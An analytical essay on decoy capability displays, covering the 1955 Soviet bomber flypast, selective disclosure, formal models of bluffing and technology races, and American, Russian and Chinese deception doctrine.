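# Decoy capability displays and how rivals misallocate AI investment in response

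## What counts as a decoy display

A decoy capability display is a public show of a military or technical capability that overstates or misrepresents what its owner has, staged so that a rival will spend money on the wrong thing. The usual example is the Soviet Aviation Day of 1955, when apparently the same ten Bison heavy bombers flew around the reviewing stand in different formations. According to the CIA's introduction to its declassified estimates, *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the flypast suggested at least twenty working aircraft and a total force of up to forty, and American estimates of Soviet bomber production then rose far above the true figure. Videos of drone swarms, demonstrations of AI systems and their scores on published tests now raise similar suspicions.

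A capability display is any public showing of a capability, such as a parade, a missile test, a video, an announcement or a benchmark score (the result on a standard test that developers use to compare AI systems). Most capability displays are roughly honest. A decoy display misrepresents the capability, and its sender intends it to draw a rival's spending. A misleading display that draws such spending unintentionally is an accidental decoy. Misallocation is spending that the rival would not have chosen had it known the true state of the displayed capability. This definition is awkward because it compares what a state did with a choice it never got to make, but defining misallocation as spending that turned out to be useless would include sensible precautions, such as fire insurance in a year without a fire.

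A truthful display can also be expensive for a rival. The United States developed the B-1 bomber openly, and Mahnken (2020) argues in *Selective Disclosure*, a think-tank study of when to reveal or hide weapons, that American strategists had good reason to expect it to reinforce the Soviet Union's already heavy spending on air defence. This is cost imposition, which means making a competitor spend more on its response than the original action cost. But the B-1 really could fly low, so a Soviet planner with perfect knowledge of it might have bought much the same radars.

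Inflatable tanks mislead commanders, not finance ministries. They draw an air strike or a division to the wrong place, and the effect is over in hours or weeks. The US Army's 2019 manual on deception, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised, describes similar effects, such as a commander delaying a decision until it is too late or sending forces far from the real operation. The manual also says that some deceptions work by confirming what the target already believes, which leaves him "especially certain and very wrong", and this idea does apply to budgets. Heuer (1981) applied experimental psychology to intelligence work in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* and likewise concluded that deception can reinforce a belief far more easily than change one. A decoy display is therefore most likely to work on a rival that already fears the capability on show.

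A government that keeps a weapon secret hopes its rival will spend nothing against it for as long as possible, whereas one that stages a decoy display wants the spending to start. Secrecy can also distort a rival's budget, since a state that does not know about stealth aircraft will keep buying radars that cannot detect them. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe the choice to reveal or conceal as a trade-off between the political advantage of signalling a secret capability and the wartime value of hiding it. They argue that states are more likely to signal when they could replace the capability with a duplicate and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. Selective disclosure reveals some capabilities and hides others to provoke a chosen response, and it need not involve any falsehood.

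### Why a display can move a budget

Weapons take so long to build that a state usually has to start paying for its response before it knows whether the threat is real. Major American programmes now take more than twelve years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The budget cycle adds to the delay, since a new programme due to start in fiscal year 2025 had to be conceived by 2023 at the latest. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) criticises the need for programmes to secure long-term funding before the military knows what it needs. At that pace, a judgment about a rival made in 2026 determines which weapons arrive around 2040.

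A state making such judgments knows its own forces well, its competitor's forces imperfectly, and its competitor's plans even less, as Mahnken points out. In March 1956, American intelligence agencies estimated how heavily the Soviet Union could attack the United States by mid-1959. In the foreword, which the CIA has since published, they conceded that current evidence was incomplete and in places fragmentary, and that a forecast three years ahead had to rest partly on judgments of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They judged that those leaders would put substantial effort into long-range bombers. A single flypast can greatly influence a forecast that relies so much on guesses about what the other side will want.

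Visible capabilities are better placed than hidden ones to attract a rival's spending, partly because nobody budgets against a weapon they have not heard of. Mahnken adds that a hidden capability looks like a distant possibility, if rivals notice it at all, while showing one that is still in testing can make its deployment seem imminent and so create a need to counter it now.

Psychology also helps decoys work. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, and vivid or recent events come to mind most easily. By contrast, people fail to notice when information is missing. Heuer describes an experiment in which one group of experts got a full "fault tree", a diagram of everything that might go wrong with a complex system, and another group got a version with parts removed. The second group did not notice the gaps, which should have been easy to spot, and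 its judgments suffered.

Displays can also help officials inside the rival state argue for a response. A general who wants more interceptors can show a budget committee a photograph of a bomber, but has nothing comparable for a programme that may not exist. Mahnken allows, though, that secrecy may also lead a state to spend money on countermeasures to things it has only imagined.

### Why states and companies put capabilities on show

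Deterrence is the most familiar motive for displaying a weapon. A secret weapon can't deter a rival. Mahnken quotes Ronald Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, on this point: "There's no deterrence in a black program." A state that shows a missile for this reason wants to discourage its rival from attacking, and it may well exaggerate what the missile can do. But if the rival responds by building missile defences, that is a side effect, and often an unwelcome one.

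Governments also display weapons to impress their own citizens, and makers display them to sell. At the 2018 Zhuhai air show, Chinese exhibitors showed a mock-up of the CH-7, an uncrewed combat aircraft, long before there was anything to deliver. Military programme offices also publicise good results at home because their next year's funding depends on them. AI companies publish benchmark scores for customers and investors, but foreign defence ministries can read them just as easily.

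The remaining motive is to steer a rival's budget, and only this motive makes a misleading display a decoy. It is usually mixed with others. On 22 August 1980, during a presidential campaign, the American defence secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing stealth technology, which he said "alters the military balance significantly". Those words suggest deterrence, but Mahnken reports that the announcement served in part to deflect criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1, and that the first stealth aircraft would soon need budgets too large to hide. The announcement shocked the programme's own managers, so it seems less likely to have been a long-prepared move against Moscow. *U.S. Military Signals to China in the Asia-Pacific, 2015–2022* (Qi and Li, 2023) compares American naval patrols, B-52 flights and media coverage, and concludes that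 the motives may be both to deter a challenger and to sustain support at home.

### The four questions

Whether a display worked as a decoy comes down to four questions:

1. Was the display misleading?
2. Did the sender mean it to steer the rival's spending?
3. Did the rival spend because of it?
4. Did the rival waste that money?

Different records answer each of them, and it's rare for all the records to survive.

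Analysts can judge whether a display misled once they learn the real capability. For a bomber, the evidence might be a production count, and the CIA now puts total Bison production at fewer than a hundred. For other weapons, it might be test data, a captured example or performance in combat. A government can also mislead without lying, by announcing in good faith something it will never manage to build. Mahnken notes that a weapon's effectiveness stays unclear until someone uses it in battle, and that states tend to be too optimistic about their own future capabilities.

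Proof of intent has to come from the sender's own planning records, such as a deception order, meeting minutes or instructions to the people who staged the event. Recollections are weaker evidence, because someone who ran a display that preceded a rival's collapse has reason to remember it as a planned deception. American officers also face a legal obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Army's manual forbids deception activities that target or mislead Congress, the American public or the news media. An officer who kept to that rule could hardly fool a foreign government by press release, since the domestic audience would read the same release.

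The rival's budget papers are the best place to look for a link between a display and spending. The dates in them matter more than the stated reasons, because a ministry that wants money will cite whatever threat is in the news. The year a project began and its funding before the display are harder to misrepresent.

To judge whether a rival's response was wasteful, an analyst has to know the real capability and have some idea of what the rival would have bought instead. The answer can also change over time. In 1987 the Soviet Union added a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to its plans for defeating American missile defences. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig's study of Soviet internal documents, records two flight tests in 1990 and then an interruption when the country broke up. An auditor in 1992 would probably have judged the money wasted, but Russia tested the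 vehicle again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to a new generation of American defences.

### Crediting waste to deception afterwards

States waste a great deal of money on weapons without being deceived by a rival. The US Army's augmented-reality headset for soldiers has gone through three acquisition efforts in eight years, according to GAO. Nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions do not meet soldiers' needs and are going into storage. GAO blames American habits, such as the pressure to commit funds quickly so that another programme does not get them. If a rival had displayed a similar headset in 2018, this waste would now look like the result of a successful deception.

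So waste alone doesn't show that a display was a decoy, even when the waste follows the display. In one of the best-known examples in the literature, the Soviet Union built the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile, both very expensive, in response to American programmes for fast, high-flying aircraft. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft, and relied on bombers that flew low, which the MiG-25 and the SA-5 were poorly suited to stop. Mahnken lists this as an example of a "dead end", a demonstration that seeks to send an adversary down an unproductive path. Much of the Soviet spending does look wasted, but he offers no evidence that anyone in Washington planned it, or that the aircraft programmes were anything other than real projects that the United States later dropped. On that evidence the case is at most an accidental decoy, and arguably not a decoy at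 all, since it isn't clear that the displays misrepresented anything.

Heuer best explains why analysts are so ready to see deception. People look for order and overestimate how far other governments follow a coherent plan, and they overlook accidents, blunders, bargaining between departments and badly executed orders. Deception is an especially orderly and purposeful explanation, and finding it makes the analyst look perceptive. It also fits almost any fact. If the sender's files contain no plan, an analyst can conclude that the plan was very secret. Heuer calls the hypothesis "almost immune to disconfirmation" once someone has assumed it. The historical record is also skewed, because historians write more about successful deceptions than about cases without deception.

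A similar error has occurred in wartime. Barton Whaley, a historian of deception whose work Heuer draws on, found ten cases in which one side's detailed plans fell into enemy hands before an attack. The enemy believed all five sets of plans that were fabricated and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fabrications. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that suspicious people are good at telling a trick from an accident.

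Even the 1955 flypast is a less certain example of a decoy display than its reputation suggests. According to the CIA account, American analysts "subsequently attributed" the bomber scare to a Soviet deception, but the account cites no Soviet order to deceive anyone or to influence the American budget.

A rival's own papers can sometimes show whether a display changed its spending, and the effect may turn out to be small. Some people argue that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence research programme that Reagan launched in 1983 and critics called Star Wars, pushed the Soviet Union into a technological race it could not afford. Podvig's study of the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's central apparatus, counts against this view. It found no evidence that the American programme, or the Soviet response to it, added substantially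 to the burden of Soviet military spending. The Soviet leadership did approve two very large packages of research on missile defence and space weapons in July 1985, and that decision alone would suggest a costly response. But although some of the projects were new and some got faster schedules, most were already under way. The space-based laser, for instance, dated from 1976. Soviet industry had gathered its existing work, including nearly every launcher and satellite programme in the country, under a heading that was likely to attract money.

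## Formal models of showing, hiding and bluffing

Ten bombers circling a reviewing stand look the same whether the air force has ten more or a hundred more. A small air force could stage the 1955 flypast about as cheaply as a large one, so it is odd that anyone drew conclusions from it. Political scientists study this puzzle with formal models, which are simplified games. The modeller gives each player a goal, some information and a few possible moves, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change given what the others are doing. Such a model can show which conditions make a bluff worthwhile, but archival research is needed to find out how often real governments meet them.

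### Why a cheap display should persuade nobody

Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2009) sets out the standard argument for states in a crisis. A state that expects to do well in a war would like its opponent to know this and make concessions. Simply asserting its strength won't persuade the opponent, because a weak state could make the same claim without losing or risking anything. The strong state needs a costly signal, an action so expensive or risky that a weak state would be worse off imitating it even if the imitation worked. Publicly staking the government's reputation can be such a signal, because a leader who expects to back down will not want to lose standing at home.

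The same argument applies to budgets. If states with and without a weapon can film the same video at the same cost, both will film it, and a rational rival learns nothing from it.

One exception is Trager's (2010) *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, which models two states that bargain over two issues at once and finds that costless messages can then change beliefs dramatically. But this result concerns a state's resolve, which can vary from one issue to the next, while whether a missile flies does not depend on the issue.

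### A budget example

An invented example shows how much someone could gain by changing the beliefs of a rival's defence ministry. The ministry has 100 units to divide between countering capability A, which it has seen on display, and capability B, which it knows is real. If A is real, it matters as much as B. Spending has diminishing returns, so spending x on A is worth √x if A is real, and spending the rest on B is worth √(100 − x). If the ministry thinks A is real with probability p, the expected value of its budget is p√x + √(100 − x).

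At the best split, the last unit spent on A is worth as much as the last unit spent on B, so p/(2√x) = 1/(2√(100 − x)). This gives x = 100p²/(1 + p²).

| Belief that A is real (p) | Best spending on A | Value if A is false | Value if A is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.4 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.6 | 26.5 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| 0.8 | 39.0 | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

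A display that raises p from 0.2 to 0.8 raises spending on A from about 4 to about 39. If A is false, the rival's budget is worth 7.8 instead of 9.8, a loss of about 20%. This loss is smaller than the 35% of the budget diverted because the rival cuts the least useful spending on B first.

Spending also barely moves while belief is low. Raising belief from 0 to 0.2 shifts four units of spending, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 shifts nearly thirteen. So even without the psychology that Heuer describes, a decoy display changes a rival's spending more if the rival already half believes in the threat.

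Ignoring every display can also hurt the rival. If A is real and the rival stays at 0.2, it gets 11.8 instead of a possible 14.1.

A rational rival raises its belief from 0.2 to 0.8 only if a state that has A is sixteen times as likely to stage the display as a state that lacks it. This limits how common fakes can be. Suppose that every state with A shows it. If one in sixteen of the states without A fakes the display, seeing it still justifies a belief of 0.8. If a quarter do, the belief after a display is 0.5 and the rival spends 20 units on A. If they all do, the belief stays at 0.2 and the rival spends 4.

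How common faking becomes depends on what a fake costs. If a fake costs its sender as much as 20 diverted units are worth to it, faking spreads until a quarter of the states without A do it, and beyond that point a fake gains its sender less than it costs. Bluffs work in this example only because most displays are honest. If fakes are free, every state without A fakes and the display has no effect.

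A rival that fears underestimating A more than overestimating it is easier to exploit. Suppose a real A would do twice as much harm as B, so that the first term becomes 2p√x. The rival then spends about 14 units on A if it thinks the probability that A is real is 0.2, and about 72 if it thinks the probability is 0.8. If A is false, a display that moves the rival from the first belief to the second reduces the value of its budget by more than 40%. The rival is right to hedge against the worse outcome, but a sender that knows this can push it into spending too much on A.

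Governments may also overshoot because bureaucracies tend to inflate threats. Jensen (2024) describes this tendency as natural in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### When a state shows a real secret

A state with a real secret weapon worries that showing it will reveal too much. Green and Long's theory deals with "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once the opponent understands the weakness they exploit. Unlike a tank, which still works after the enemy has read about it, an exploit for a flaw in enemy software is of little use once the enemy has patched the flaw.

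Green and Long pointed out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) that an owner who merely announces a secret capability will probably not be believed, while one who demonstrates it helps the opponent build a countermeasure.

Their two conditions for showing a capability anyway are that it has a substitute and that the adversary will struggle to respond. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from International Security, the journal that published the theory, Austin Long explained that the ideal capability to show has substitutes and exploits a weakness that takes years to fix. A capability that is unique and easy to counter should stay hidden permanently. Capabilities that meet only one condition are harder to judge, and Long does not regard the two conditions as a complete list.

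Some Cold War cases fit this pattern. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily, and the United States kept the programme secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio traffic. The United States had other ways of listening, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet air defence forces, a powerful bureaucracy that was likely to resist them.

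Submarine tracking is the main case because the United States first hid its capability and later showed it. In the 1960s it could find Soviet missile submarines, and it regarded this ability as a unique source of warning about a major war. It kept the ability secret because it expected the Soviet Union to fix the problem easily if it found out. A spy ring led by John Walker then gave the secret away, and the Soviet navy moved its submarines close to home and gave them longer-range missiles. By the 1980s the United States had recovered much of the capability and was confident that Soviet yards would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew why they needed them. American admirals became much more open about the capability, including in testimony to Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain", meaning an American military industry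 too large to match. It was an honest display with a competitive purpose, and Long thinks it was fairly effective.

Green and Long see the most value in revealing a secret capability during long-term peacetime competition. In a major war, a state simply uses the weapon. In a crisis, revealing it may frighten the opponent into backing down, but the opponent can then repair the weakness and come back two years later, unless the state has locked in its political gain. Long-term peacetime competition offers more chances to lock in gains and to influence what forces the other side builds.

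In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), an exchange of letters with Green and Long, Allison, Herzog and colleagues raised the risk that technology spreads, which neither of the two conditions covers directly. An adversary that sees a weapon may copy it instead of countering it, a danger that Jensen also mentions. Copying would matter even if the owner had plenty of substitutes for the weapon, because the adversary would still gain a new one.

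The theory assumes that the secret weapon is real. A bluffer's incentives are almost the opposite, because a weapon that doesn't exist has no wartime value to protect and the bluffer benefits if the rival pays for a countermeasure. So a conspicuous display of a unique weapon with an easy countermeasure deserves some suspicion, since the owner of a real one would have strong reasons to keep quiet. This inference is weak when the owner has other motives for the display, such as an election campaign or an export order.

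A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, and Green and Long had themselves suggested deception about the mechanism for the same purpose. However, a state with no such mechanism can also claim to be keeping one secret.

Holmes also gives an example, from the strategist Edward Luttwak, of an expensive display that misled without any lie. Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae in plain view on the upper decks. American ships stored their missiles inside the hull and looked unimpressive, although they were more capable in combat. The Soviet ships were real and cost a great deal, so cost alone doesn't make a display informative. The cost must be one that a weaker navy could not or would not pay, and any navy can put its launchers on deck.

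### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

The CSIS study models a crisis, the setting Green and Long thought less promising. In Jensen's account, an aggressor and a defender are in a long-term competition that both regard as zero-sum, though each would rather avoid war. Neither knows the other's true military strength or determination, and the dispute may be over something they cannot divide, which is how Beijing and Washington treat Taiwan. Under these assumptions, revealing a secret capability can make sense in three situations.

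The study calls the first "reveal to substitute". A side that is much stronger than its opponent realises shows a new weapon instead of moving troops. This requires a large real gap in power and an opponent whose intelligence services notice the weapon and revise their estimates. "Reveal to reduce risk" applies when the two sides are about equal and one is gambling, perhaps because its leaders feel they are already losing. The defender shows something new to remind those leaders how badly the gamble could go. "Reveal to compensate" applies to a state whose weapons have done badly in another war and which wants its rivals to discount that evidence. Jensen infers that Russia, after its losses in Ukraine, will show off new capabilities more often than the United States in the coming years.

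This last case is the closest to a decoy display. The study treats what a state reveals as a real capability, although it acknowledges that states bluff. But a state that needs to repair its reputation gains from showing a new weapon whether or not it works, so rivals should expect more fakes from it than from a state with a good record. A rational rival would then discount all its displays, including the real ones.

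The study describes the model in words, without equations, so readers cannot check which assumption produces which result. Jensen prefers a model to historical cases partly because most states conceal or exaggerate their power, which leaves an uneven record. That is a fair reason for building a model, but the uneven record also makes it hard to count how often a state has been in any of the three situations.

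### Pretending to be weak

A state may also want its rival to underestimate its capabilities. In late November 1950 American commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, and General MacArthur launched an offensive to finish the war by Christmas. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 troops there. Slantchev finds the secrecy puzzling because China wanted to deter the Americans from unifying Korea by force, and a visible army might have deterred them.

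In his model, one player demands a share of a prize, and the opponent accepts or fights. Unlike in most crisis models, an opponent that decides to fight can first pay to mobilise more forces, which is worthwhile only against a strong player. A strong player therefore wants to look strong while bargaining and weak once the fighting starts. In equilibrium it sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak player, giving up a better deal for the chance to fight an unprepared enemy.

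In a made-up example, mobilising costs 15% of the prize and raises the opponent's chance of winning by 35 percentage points against a strong player and by 5 against a weak one. The opponent should then mobilise only if it thinks the chance of facing a strong player is above one third. If it starts at even odds, the strong player can feign weakness half the time without raising the opponent's estimate above that threshold. If the 35 points become 45, mobilising matters more and a successful deception is worth more, but the threshold falls to a quarter and the strong player can feign weakness only one time in three. Slantchev draws attention to this result because one would expect more deception when it is worth more. An opponent with more to lose takes precautions on weaker evidence, so the strong player can deceive it less often.

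In Slantchev's model, feints become more common as mobilisation gets more expensive for the opponent. Slow weapons procurement should also favour them, since a ministry that needs twelve years to field a response in effect faces a very high cost of mobilising late. A rival that has spent heavily against a showy capability A and seen little of capability B would face that cost in responding to B. But Slantchev modelled a single crisis with one decision to mobilise, whereas a rival budgeting over many years gets more chances to discover B.

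A state that sends no costly signal may still be strong, and an analyst who dismisses it because it has shown nothing impressive repeats the mistake of 1950.

### Races for a new technology

In models of technology races, competitors give up safety, rather than money, to go faster. Researchers use these models to study whether competitors give up more or less safety when they know more about one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, but their model also fits other races with a large prize for finishing first.

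Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling, and it chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. If another team succeeds, the loser gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing.

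With two teams, a ceiling of 2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. When everything is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak. Low enmity can make private capabilities riskier than public ones. With a ceiling of 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public.

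In the earlier model the highest score always wins, which isn't true of real research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a lead only improves the odds. A parameter called decisiveness determines by how much. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, about 65% when it is 6 and over 99% when it is 50. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the paper's plotted example, where enmity is high, this happens when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that level public knowledge is less dangerous, mainly because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

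An honest display makes a capability public, so these results imply that it can either calm a race or speed it up, depending on how close the competitors are. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 as an example of a close race. President Eisenhower had not been hurrying the American programme, but the United States launched its own satellite within four months. The researchers contrast this with South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. They chose both cases to illustrate the model, and neither case tests it.

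Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss a bluff by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". On their reading, Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would believe itself far behind and give way. The Americans did believe it, but they responded by building missiles as fast as they could, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. A false claim to be ahead can therefore make a rival spend more instead of giving up. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a Soviet lead backed by real demonstrations might have discouraged the Americans, whereas the boast led them to guess that they were weak and left them willing to take risks to catch up.

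Players in both race models either know a capability or don't, and none can fake one, so the missile bluff is an extension of the model, not one of its results. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing other research, note that overestimating a rival can lead a state to put too much into capability and too little into safety. They quote Albert Einstein, who later said that had he known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Fear and missing information led to that overestimate without any German display.

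How a laggard reacts also depends on hostility. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe. In its model, a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader holds back a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that a wide gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A display that exaggerates the sender's lead could therefore make a less hostile rival more cautious and a more hostile one reckless.

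To apply these models to a particular race, an analyst would need a value for decisiveness, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is hard to quantify. For the atomic bomb, they infer it from how certain the participants sounded. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of the figures, and the Americans increased funding drastically. The method works tolerably well eighty years later, when the scientists' papers are open, but a ministry watching a rival's display has to guess how decisive the technology is.

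## Deception doctrine in the United States, Russia and China

The clearest proposal for using displays to misdirect a rival's research spending comes from an American think tank. Official doctrine and military theory in the United States, Russia and China mostly deal with fooling commanders, their staffs and their sensors, although some Russian authors believe the United States once tricked the Soviet Union into exhausting its economy.

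Doctrinal writing on deception is evidence of what planners want, but it doesn't show what happens to their targets. In *Deception in Soviet military doctrine and operations*, Hamilton (1986) quotes a distinction between lying and deceiving, under which someone whose false story nobody believes is still a liar but has not deceived anyone.

### Selective disclosure

Mahnken sorts weapons programmes by what a rival can see and when. A government announces a standard programme, such as the B-1 bomber, at the start and publishes its cost, schedule and rough capabilities as the work proceeds. Without good intelligence, the rival still usually can't design an effective counter until the weapon is in service, or until it has seen the weapon in combat or obtained one. In a classified programme, the government hides the weapon or its key features to delay that response. The F-117 stealth aircraft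 first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988. Such secrecy is expensive, and added perhaps 10 to 15% to the cost of the B-2 bomber.

A government uses selective disclosure to provoke the response that secrecy postpones. A staged demonstration can give a rival details it would normally have to wait for, and so tempt it to start on a countermeasure early. Mahnken describes three kinds of demonstration. Signals announce a new capability and a willingness to use it, as when an American B-52 sank an amphibious ship in an exercise called Resultant Fury. Dead ends, for which his example is the Soviet MiG-25, draw the rival into unproductive work. Divestitures get a last use out of an ageing weapon by showing it openly, so that the rival spends money on countering it and gives less attention to its successor. The weapon in a divestiture can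 be one that works or used to work, with the rival wrong only about how much longer it will matter.

He suggests five things to consider before showing a capability: how much the rival thinks it matters, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how fast the rival could counter it, how much effort that would take, and how easily the owner could make the next move. The third and fourth criteria lead to much the same advice as Green and Long's theory, which is to hide what a rival can counter easily and show what it can't. The criteria suit real weapons better than invented ones, since the owner of a fake mainly has to consider how soon the rival will discover that it's fake.

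Some of his suggestions are decoy displays or come close to them. One is to hint at a capability that doesn't exist yet, or "may not exist at all", to complicate the rival's planning and strengthen deterrence. Another is to use abandoned projects from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the armed services' laboratories, which he thinks have probably built up a stockpile of them. He also suggests revealing that work in areas such as autonomy (machines that act without human control), hypersonic weapons and directed energy is further along than the rival believes. As he puts it, this would be an honest disclosure, since the advance would be real. But elsewhere he describes making a programme look closer to deployment than it is, and doing this with autonomy would be a decoy display.

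Mahnken suggests that a government could publicise its interest in an emerging field, such as quantum physics, to "trigger a costly research and development response" from a rival. The publicity would have no new capability behind it, and might consist of several unrelated pieces of news meant to misdirect the rival or provoke it into investing. He gives no example of a government doing this with a field of science, so the proposal is untested.

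It would also require very good intelligence. While the United States was developing stealth aircraft, it had a spy, Adolf Tolkachev, among the chief designers of a Soviet radar bureau. In 1984 the CIA could estimate that the Soviet Union would probably not deploy a stealth aircraft before the 1990s. Mahnken concedes that Americans understand China and Russia less well today than they understood the late Soviet Union, and he wants a dedicated intelligence effort before any decision to reveal or conceal. Without one, an American planner who saw China start a quantum programme after such publicity could not tell whether the publicity had caused it.

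Several of these ideas are older. Kevin Lewis wrote *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation* for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in 1989. Mahnken cites Lewis on the danger that rivals who cannot see secret American weapons will become overconfident, the value of showing ageing weapons, and the need to find channels that the rival trusts. He also cites Lewis on why officials may refuse to try any of this, because they give more weight to the risks of disclosure than to its hypothetical benefits. Lewis was writing about deterrence, as his title suggests, and Mahnken does not trace the dead-end demonstration to him.

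### What American officers learn about deception

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) sets out the principles of deception in the US Army and joint manuals. Planners should target the thinking of an enemy decision maker and treat the enemy's reconnaissance system only as a way to reach him. They should also get him to take a specific decision, since a false belief that changes nothing is useless to them. NATO planners add that the enemy's own sensors must be able to confirm the false story in time. These principles don't rule out deceiving a defence minister about a research programme, but they tie each deception to a commander's mission and a timetable of days or months.

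The U.S. Army calls deception that confirms a false belief "ambiguity-decreasing". The Federation of American Scientists reports that it often works on a strong-minded commander who accepts risk. Ambiguity-increasing deception only confuses the enemy, and tends to work on an indecisive commander who avoids risk.

The difference also affects how much a rival spends. In the earlier budget example, a ministry that thinks a false capability is as likely as not to be real spends only about half as much on it as one that is 80% sure. Confusion might even save the rival money if its ministry waits for better information before buying anything. Pretending that a particular weapon is nearly ready is probably a better way to waste a rival's money than hinting vaguely at poorly understood science, because it encourages a definite false belief, while vague hints mostly create confusion.

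### Maskirovka and reflexive control

The Russian word *maskirovka* means disguise or camouflage, but it covers much more. Ryan and Singer quote the analyst Morgan Maier, who says its central theme is a believable falsehood that conceals the truth. The Russian army had a school for it as early as 1904, which closed in 1929 after producing manuals for later generations. Hamilton, an Air Force captain who had run a deception programme, studied Soviet deception mainly on battlefields and during invasions. He deliberately left out most political and strategic deception, so his focus on commanders is little evidence of whether Soviet planners also thought about American budgets.

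*Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) defines reflexive control as giving an opponent specially prepared information so that he voluntarily makes the decision the sender wants. The theory began in the 1960s with Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematician and psychologist who worked at a Defence Ministry computing centre. In a passage from a 1968 book by Lefebvre and Georgy Smolyan, translated in *Reflexive Control and Disinformation in Putin's Wars* (King, 2017), the sender controls the opponent by "giving him the grounds from which he can logically deduce his own solution". Lefebvre later moved to the United States, where the theory had caught the attention of Western specialists by 1986, according to *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chatikul, 1986).

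To do this, the sender first has to work out the opponent's "filter", the ideas and experience he uses to tell true information from false. The sender then looks for a weak point in the filter and supplies information that will get through it. Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian author whom Thomas discusses, grades each side by its "degree of reflex". A side that ignores the other's thinking has a degree of zero. A side that models the other but assumes the other is not modelling it has a degree of one. A side that allows for being modelled has a degree of two.

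A military parade can illustrate degrees of strategic reasoning. A foreign attaché who assumes that an army parades whatever it owns, without thinking about him, is at degree one. An organiser who knows that attachés reason this way and puts a dummy missile on the trailer is at degree two. An attaché who expects the dummy is at degree three, but he may also dismiss a real missile.

Russian lists of techniques include several that would suit a decoy display. Major General M. D. Ionov recommended weapons tests, "weapons bluffing", publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine, and provoking the enemy into retaliation that uses up his forces, assets and time. Colonel S. A. Komov listed "exhaustion", which means getting the enemy to carry out useless operations so that he enters combat with reduced resources. These techniques resemble cost imposition, but they target the resources of an army that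 is fighting or about to fight. Laboratories and procurement do not appear in either list as Thomas reports it.

Captain F. Chausov, a naval officer, added a measure of risk that compares what a force will achieve whatever the enemy does with what its commander projects for the situation he expects. The larger the difference, the more the plan depends on the enemy behaving as expected. By this standard a decoy display is fairly low-risk if the state spends little on it, because the state loses little if the rival ignores the fake and some credibility if the rival exposes it.

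Thomas illustrates the theory with the Moscow crisis of October 1993, when opponents of President Yeltsin occupied the parliament building. By his account, the police let demonstrators overrun one of their communications posts, and the authorities then broadcast a staged conversation in which two senior officers discussed storming the building. Within minutes the leaders of the occupation came out and urged the crowd to seize the television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them. The story fits the theory well, but Thomas heard it from an Interior Ministry lieutenant in 1994, and the leaders might have sent the crowd there anyway.

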